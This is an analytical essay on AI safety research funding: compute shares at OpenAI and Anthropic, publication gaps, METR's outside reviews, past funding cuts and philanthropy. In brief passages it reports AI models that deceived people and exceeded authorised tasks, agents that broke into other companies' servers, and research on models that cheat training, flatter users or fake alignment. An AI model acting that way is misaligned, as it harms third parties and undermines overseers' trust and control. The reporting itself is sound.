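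Anthropic's chief executive gives a reason to expect some growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show many of the relevant failures, so Amodei now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He argues for this extra time but does not set a safety share. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an international agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gives principles for legislation. They include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing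 the Frontier Essay*.

Many people in the industry share the concern. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These statements fit the race models, in which a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

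They also fit a less generous reading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A rule can be sound even if it benefits the company proposing it, but that company's interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rule.

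In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence. On this view, a minimum share of company compute would leave much of the problem unaddressed. A hospital that checks a model's answers, or a bank that can recover from an AI-assisted attack, is better protected whichever company made the model. But resilience works best when people can survive the damage and learn from it, which may be impossible in the catastrophes that the race models concern.

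### Whether faster progress could be safer

Slower progress also means living longer with the risks of current systems. At a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, an extra year carries a risk of about 11% if nobody learns how to make the systems safer. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster technological development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* adopts their distinction between danger that builds up with time and danger that comes from each new advance.

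Gan's model includes both kinds, so it can show when the objection holds. In the baseline, the benefit of extra time for safety research is more than five times the harm from longer exposure. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the harm would exceed the benefit, and slowing capability research would increase the danger. The two are equal when safety research is about 16% as productive as in the baseline.

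Speed would be the safer choice only if safety research were much less effective than Gan assumes. But Gan's figure for its effectiveness comes from the AI Futures Project's example, not from measurements. To test the model, Gan says, researchers would need to measure, among other things, the rate at which particular safety work reduces risk. They can't get that rate from counts of papers or benchmark results.

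## What AI companies promise, spend and publish

Companies seldom publish how they divide their compute, so Gan had to assume the split for a frontier company. But companies have made promises about it, and in 2026 Anthropic released a measurement.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over those four years.

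The words "to date" fixed the promise at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while its total kept growing. People often remember it as 20% of all OpenAI's compute, which would have been a far bigger promise. OpenAI's spending on compute has risen about threefold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year, tripled that every year, and gave the team 20 units each year, the team's share would fall from 20% to 7%, then 2%, then less than 1%. Over the four years, the team would receive 80 of 4,000 units, or 2%.

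If the pledge meant 20 units in total, the share would be 0.5%. The wording allows both readings. It is also unclear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Including them would make the pledge larger.

In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team's compute allocation had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, made a similar complaint publicly, writing on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups.

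Safety research continued at OpenAI after the team was disbanded. But the company had not specified in its announcement how it would count the 20% or when it would report on it. Outsiders had to rely on leaks and resignation posts to learn what had happened to the 20%.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, proposed that frontier companies track how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

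Anthropic's share was measured against research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. It was lower than the roughly 9% in Gan's reference case and less than a fifth of the one-third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had asked for, although they meant a third of budgets and included work on ethical use.

Even a small share of Anthropic's compute is a lot of money. Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If research took 55% of that, as in Gan's case, and safety took 6% of the research, safety compute would have cost around $300 million in three months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Six percent of the training spending would be about $250 million for the year. Spending on safety could therefore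 have grown several times over even if its share stayed the same.

Eight days is also a short sample, about 2% of a year. Companies train large models in bursts, so safety's share would be lower during a big training run than between runs, even if safety researchers did the same work in both periods. Interpreting a rise or fall would require figures for at least several months.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic also cautioned that the share of compute spent on safety does not measure its overall safety effort. Safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. This is a reasonable caution, since a researcher who spends a month tracing how a small model decides whether to answer a question uses little compute but still earns a full month's salary. A count of staff would probably give safety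 a higher share, and Anthropic could show whether it does by publishing one.

Two news reports agree on the 6% but disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes AI-driven research as 12% of Anthropic's research compute. 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that safety took 12% of the compute *within* AI-driven research. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If 杨 is right, safety gets twice its usual share of compute in this growing part of the research, so its overall share may rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

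Anthropic chose compute as a metric partly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But counting chips is easier than classifying the research they were used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) devotes a separate supplement to distinguishing capability research from other research.

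Days before releasing the 6% figure, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. Both statements can be true, since "efforts" may include staff, policy work and publications. But nobody can check the "substantial fraction" without knowing what total it refers to, and the only share given as a number, 6%, is small.

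### What investors and recruits hear

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter against revenue of $11.6 billion. The compute figure combines spending on chips used to answer customers' questions with spending on those used to train and study models, so investors cannot work out from it what safety research costs.

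Anthropic also told investors that it wants to keep improving its revenue per dollar of compute, which was a little over two dollars. Compute used for research lowers that ratio at first. Capability research can make up for this later by producing a model that sells, but a study of how a model might deceive its developers is less likely to, unless buyers care about the findings. An investor who watches this ratio closely would have some reason to prefer capability research, whatever the company's founders want.

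In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as an attempt to look like an ordinary business. He complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, as the race models would predict.

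Amodei presents safety as something that attracts people. The November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, wins recruits because of it, and so pushes competitors to copy it. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

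The mechanism is plausible, since frontier companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei gives no numbers for it in the essay, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. If he is right, these are the kind of sacrifices that Mowshowitz thinks the company preferred not to stress to people buying its shares.

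OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

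This is good evidence that a known failure can stop a release, even in the middle of a race, but weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of business. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and few companies would give it access to their accounts. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case mostly shows that a company can have both safety and commercial reasons to fix a fault when customers would notice it.

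### What companies publish

Since AI companies rarely release spending figures, outsiders often judge their priorities by their publications. One count of research listed on company websites up to 2025 covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose list began only in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety. Safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, while it rose over time at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

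The fall may be an artefact, because the count left out Anthropic's separate website for alignment research, where many of its safety posts appear. Anthropic has also begun to write more about its products, which lowers safety's share of posts even if the research stays the same. DeepMind's list is hard to compare with the others because it includes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with language models.

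A more serious problem with counting publications is that companies keep most of their research on frontier capabilities secret, because rivals could copy it, but have less reason to hide their safety research. Suppose a company completes 100 capability projects and 20 safety projects in a year, and publishes 10 of each. Readers might conclude that it divides its research equally, when safety's real share is 17%. If the company published only 5 of its capability projects, safety's share of its publications would rise to 67% with no change in the research.

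Published work therefore probably overstates how much of frontier companies' work is on safety. Trends are also hard to interpret, since a rising share may mean more safety research or just more secrecy about everything else. Publications are better evidence of which failures a company studies, as long as it is equally open about all of them.

### Which problems companies study least

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, meaning work that identifies or reduces harm, or makes models more dependable. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

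Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, against 12% of the universities', though secrecy about capabilities research would raise the companies' figure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues were more worried about the topics being studied. Most of the companies' work concerned aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias had come to be done mostly at universities. To find out who studied the problems of AI systems in use, they searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas. Among all generative AI papers, including those not about safety, only 4% of the companies' and 6% of the universities' matched any of these areas.

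The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the raw counts obscure a difference. The table also gives the number of matching papers per 1,000, calculated from the published totals.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 | Universities, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
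| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Effects on behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. This fits the idea that buyers pay for reliability, since they notice inaccuracies themselves. Companies published on misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate, and the people who receive misinformation are often not the ones paying for the model that produced it. The gap in medicine may have a simpler explanation, since universities tend to have medical schools and hospitals close by.

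Companies published the fewest papers on copyright, on advertising and hiring, and on effects on behaviour. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from companies or universities on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, and only four on the filters and moderation systems around a model. Universities did no better than companies on effects on behaviour, so commercial interest can't fully explain that gap. The time it takes to follow real users is probably another reason.

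The method doesn't count a paper on "factuality" under accuracy unless its title or abstract also contains one of the chosen terms. It does count papers that only mention finance, even if they have nothing to do with risk, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. Several of the company counts are so low that two more papers would change the companies' ranking. The data end in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in safety research.

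Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The first is financial, since detailed research on a product's harms could put off customers, attract regulators or help someone suing the company. The second is a school of thought that sees the model itself as the source of danger and gives priority to unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. Silva blamed ideology for a similar pattern at conferences. The two explanations predict different behavior, since a company worried only about lawsuits should avoid embarrassing findings of every kind. Anthropic, however, has published research on flattery and on models that cheat their training, both of which it found in its own systems.

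University researchers can't easily fill the gaps, because the companies hold the evidence and largely decide whether anyone else can study these failures. A company can see how millions of people use its chatbot, which answers they complain about and what its own tests found. Outsiders mostly have press reports and a few collections of old conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples and accredited auditors more, with legal protection for those who take part.

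### Who decides what comes out

Company researchers usually need permission to publish. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" work on generative AI. Current and former researchers told them that the company had become less willing to release findings that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad compared with rivals. Strauss and colleagues found that public research declined at most of the institutions they tracked between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They attribute this partly to competition and partly to DeepMind's shift from a research laboratory to a product developer.

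An embargo on capability research makes safety research look like a larger share of a company's work than it is. Blocking unflattering results has the opposite effect, because it keeps some of the most useful work on failures out of the published record. Outsiders can seldom tell which of the two explains a missing paper.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 concerned what safety researchers may tell people outside the company. OpenAI had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October there were reports that they had mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later both sides gave their accounts in public. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026)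 describes both.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe what they had shared.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its agents broke into another company's servers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also warned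 in the letter that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that holds valuable secrets can have good reasons to dismiss people who share them, and it may be unable to explain the dismissals without revealing more. But a rule about sensitive information can cover almost anything a safety researcher would need to tell an outside evaluator. Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who finds an awkward result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outsiders, and may decide not to share it outside the company.

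Companies sometimes publish failures that nobody else would have found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The company missed one of these cases in its first search and found it while gathering records to share with METR.

### An outside check

METR's work at Anthropic gives the best view so far of what outsiders find when an AI company gives them access. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, an assessment of how dangerous its own models were. In the headings of the report's limitations section, Anthropic concedes that the models might have more hidden abilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often. Three METR researchers then reviewed the section on *misalignment*, meaning models that pursue aims their developers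 did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

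Readers of the public version of the company's report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence they read was true.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, without wider access to Anthropic's data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after hearing its comments. In this case, the company allowed some harsh criticism to appear.

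A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses, and that its access lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The October review weakens the suspicion that METR would go easy on the company, but doesn't answer the point about access. An evaluator with legal powers might find different problems from one that needs the company's permission, but nobody can compare the two until such an evaluator exists.

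In November METR published a deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and this time Anthropic used its right to remove material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic cut most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that cuts had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

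Anthropic's reason may well be sincere. Details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors, and by the logic of the race models, that could make everyone less safe. But the same details also show how fast the danger is growing. As AI does more of the research, evidence about capability and evidence about risk overlap more, so a company that keeps its capabilities secret will have to withhold more evidence about risk.

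METR also reviewed the August report's section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's review came out, Anthropic said in a second amendment that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2,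 Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Anyone who read only the technical report could easily have missed the warning Anthropic gave investors the next day.

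## What makes governments and foundations pay for work on failures

An outside evaluator needs access from a company and money from another source, usually a government or a foundation. Governments paid for most AI research in the field's early decades, and a well-documented failure could give them a reason to stop funding it.

### Three critiques and the cuts that followed

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of chosen Russian sentences into English. American defence, science and intelligence agencies funded machine translation for the next decade, hoping for systems that could handle Russian scientific documents. By 1964 they were worried about the lack of progress and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Hutchins (1996) describes the committee's findings in *ALPAC*.

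ALPAC considered funding the research either because it was intellectually challenging and relevant to the agencies' work, or because it would soon cut costs, improve performance or meet a practical need. The committee accepted only the second reason, and machine translation did badly by that standard. Readers could make out most of an uncorrected translation, but it was sometimes misleading or wrong. The committee assumed that it took twice as long to read as a good human translation, which made human translation cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Having people correct the output didn't help much. Documents that went through the Air Force's system took 109 days, while those sent to outside contractors took at least 65. There was no shortage of translators either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

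Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but faults the committee for comparing them with the 1954 Georgetown demonstration, in which the program translated only sentences chosen for it. The later systems had to translate unprepared scientific text, and two of the four were still prototypes. Hutchins also thinks American agencies had spent $12–13 million on domestic machine translation research, not the $20 million that people still quote from ALPAC's 1966 report.

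Substantial American funding then stopped for about twenty years. The report was clearly a major cause, but Hutchins warns against exaggerating its effect. Projects at three universities had already ended by 1964, and Georgetown's had received nothing since 1963. Two others continued into the 1970s. The committee had also supported some further research, recommending work on tools for human translators and on better ways to evaluate translations.

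The story of the perceptron is more disputed. According to Communications of the ACM, Frank Rosenblatt developed this early neural network in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what the simplest such networks could not compute.

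The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the network should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A perceptron with a single layer gives each input a weight, w₁ or w₂, adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t. To get all four cases right it would need:

- 0 ≤ t, so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0
- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that either input alone is enough
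- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that both together are not

The middle line means that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is at least 0, the sum is also greater than t, which contradicts the last line. So there are no suitable weights for training to find. Adding a second layer solves the problem, but researchers didn't have a widely used way to train such networks until the 1980s.

In the usual account, repeated in IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, the book set off the first "AI winter" and a cut in funding for neural networks. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputed this in 1996. Olazaran argues that researchers at the time could read the proofs in several ways, and that the view that they had to abandon neural networks won out because a rival approach, symbolic AI, had gained authority and control over resources. Symbolic AI works with explicit symbols and rules, and Minsky was one of its leaders. According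 to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran's sources include a Navy research official, who described how much more the defence agency ARPA gave to symbolic AI than the Navy gave to Rosenblatt. The book may therefore have justified an existing funding gap more than it created one. Rosenblatt's death in 1971 was a further setback.

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which paid for most of the country's university science, asked for a critique of AI research. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, it wanted help deciding on requests for AI grants. It chose James Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow, who promised only to describe how AI looked "to a lay person after two months" of reading. AI researchers had raised hopes of general-purpose robots. Lighthill found real gains in factory automation and in using computers to study the brain,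 but was dismissive of research on AI for its own sake.

His main technical objection was the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that searches through possible actions may solve a toy problem but fail on a real one, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. With 30 options at each step, there are about 24 million sequences of five steps.

The Council published the report in 1973 as *Artificial Intelligence: a paper symposium*, together with replies from four scientists, and British AI research slowed sharply. Many people have blamed Lighthill, but Jon Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the Council had steered this supposedly independent report in advance, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the Council was worried about costs. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close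 to practical problems, so a different author might have judged the same failures less harshly.

### Why researchers might keep quiet

In both government cases, the funders' doubts came before the critique and partly caused it. Researchers who saw the funding disappear had little reason to care which came first. Hutchins writes that for years after ALPAC an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about", and that in 1984 a conference held a panel on whether the field might suffer another ALPAC.

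This is evidence that people hid their interest in a field. We can reasonably infer that they also hid its failures, but the evidence doesn't show this directly. A group that publishes its failures risks losing its grant and may cause other groups to lose theirs, while everyone benefits from the knowledge. McDermott's complaint that AI researchers didn't document failures came ten years after ALPAC and three years after Lighthill's report was published.

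Keeping quiet about the limits of their systems also hurt researchers. The 1954 demonstration used sentences the program could handle, and ALPAC later cited its smooth output as evidence against systems attempting a much harder task. If researchers had been open about the limits from the start, they might have lost some early funding, but the committee would have had less reason to be disappointed.

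### Donors who want to hear about failures

Agencies in the 1960s wanted usable translations, so each documented failure made the research look less worth funding. For a donor who wants to prevent harm from AI, finding a failure strengthens the case for another grant. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the foundation Open Philanthropy said it was preparing for the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them". The research areas it listed included models that hide dangerous behaviour, models that only pretend to accept their training, and models that exploit weaknesses in human supervision.

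Funding work on failures gives researchers an incentive to find failures and make them sound serious. A team that spends a year looking for deception in a model and finds none has learned something useful, but it may struggle to justify a second year of funding. Conferences are already biased against negative results, and funding could create a similar bias against reporting that no failure was found.

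Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts total funding for AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Even without counting other donors in 2025, funding grew by about 60% a year from 2017 to 2025.

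The $9 million is probably too low a starting point. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and one year's share of that would exceed the $9 million total. Open Philanthropy's purpose was safety, but OpenAI went on to become one of the leading companies in capability research, so it is debatable whether the grant should count.

Not all of the recent money is for research, either. 80,000 Hours lists training programmes, forecasts and a campaign against a ban on state AI laws among the work that depends on donations. A safety share calculated from these totals would therefore overstate the share spent on studying failures.

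Companies still spend far more than these sums. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. At that rate, it would use up Coefficient's AI budget for the year in a little over nine days. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* mentions that Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round early in 2026, enough to cover that budget for thirty years.

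But most of what companies buy has nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's July share and You's estimate together suggest that its safety research costs around $300 million a quarter in compute. If so, the largest donor spends about as much in a year as one frontier company spends on compute for safety. Donors can also pay for things a company is unlikely to buy, such as an outside opinion. Coefficient gave the nonprofit Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Ben Smith, 2026). When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other organisation to analyse what had happened.

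Companies also make some outside grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service and lists failure modes among the suggested subjects. The credits help students who have no computing hardware, but they don't cover living expenses.

### How a grant is found and judged

A grant can begin with an applicant or with the funder. Julian Hazell, who did both kinds of grantmaking for two and a half years at Coefficient, calls the first passive and the second active (*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, 2026).

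Passive grantmaking starts when a researcher sends in a proposal. A grantmaker looks into the plan and the people, and writes a recommendation for senior staff if the proposal seems good enough. The grantmaker can also change the proposal, for example by asking for a larger budget for one part or by making the second half of the money depend on results from the first.

In active grantmaking, the grantmaker starts before there is a proposal, by deciding that a problem lacks attention. The grantmaker then describes a project or organisation that would work on it and looks for someone to run it. Coefficient does this publicly through *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

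AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants, according to 80,000 Hours. This involves less arithmetic than one might expect from a funder with roots in *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Applicants have reason to exaggerate the merits of their work, so grantmakers also ask former colleagues and neutral experts about them. Much of the decision depends on whether the applicant can do the job, so a serious failure mode may get no money because nobody convincing has offered to study it.

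The approach has had successes. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, describing a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project whose first group had five fellows. The project became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But funders choose which stories to tell, so a fair test would need a list of the grants that failed. Hazell also admits that many of the best examples are too sensitive to share.

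### Why the number of grantmakers limits spending

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that between 30 and 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, but warned that the figure was rough and came from 20 minutes' work. If they handle $1 billion a year in total, each is responsible for an average of $17–33 million. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw staff reject promising proposals or leave them waiting because nobody had time to examine them.

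Luke Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient, makes the same case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He writes that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient also closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time on active grantmaking. That may well produce better projects, but it gives researchers unknown to grantmakers one less way to seek funding.

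Several readers were unconvinced. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations, including METR, that could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings people in for a month or two to give away millions, and asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if those quick decisions are good. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may want money from other sources, may have asked for more only recently, or may be waiting in the queue. It might also spend an extra $10 million well, but not as well as some other organisation could.

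Marcus Abramovitch calculated that with roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would have only 28 people to keep track of, many of whom work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the slow part is finding people who don't work in the field yet.

There may also be a shortage of good ideas. Peter Favaloro, a technical AI safety grantmaker at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of staff had limited its grants. But when the foundation looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent proposals that were ready to fund.

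Muehlhauser and Hazell are well placed to know what delays their own grants, though both were also writing to recruit people. The number of grantmakers needed to distribute a billion dollars depends on how carefully they check each grant. One reader asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of proof instead of hiring, and Hazell replied that funders were already investigating less thoroughly than a year before.

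### Money that rises with AI shares

The shortage of grantmakers could soon get worse. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion. 80,000 Hours reports that Ransohoff's estimates range from $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes. If AI safety got 5% of the lower figure, that would be nearly twice what Coefficient plans to spend on it in 2026.

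Most of this wealth is in AI companies' shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price in November, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October, according to Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. The fund may do little for the study of failures, since Anthropic told Axios that much of its safety research would stay inside the company and that the fund was for other kinds of giving.

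Donors may be slow to turn their pledges into grants, and may not give the full amount. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a historian of philanthropy told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors will behave much like earlier ones and pay out closer to the minimum.

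Share prices can also fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely the frontier companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. After such a fall, the co-founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's stake about $26 billion. Chen suspects that older donors are also heavily exposed to AI, including Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money. AI safety lost a major donor in a similar way in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed and his grants stopped.

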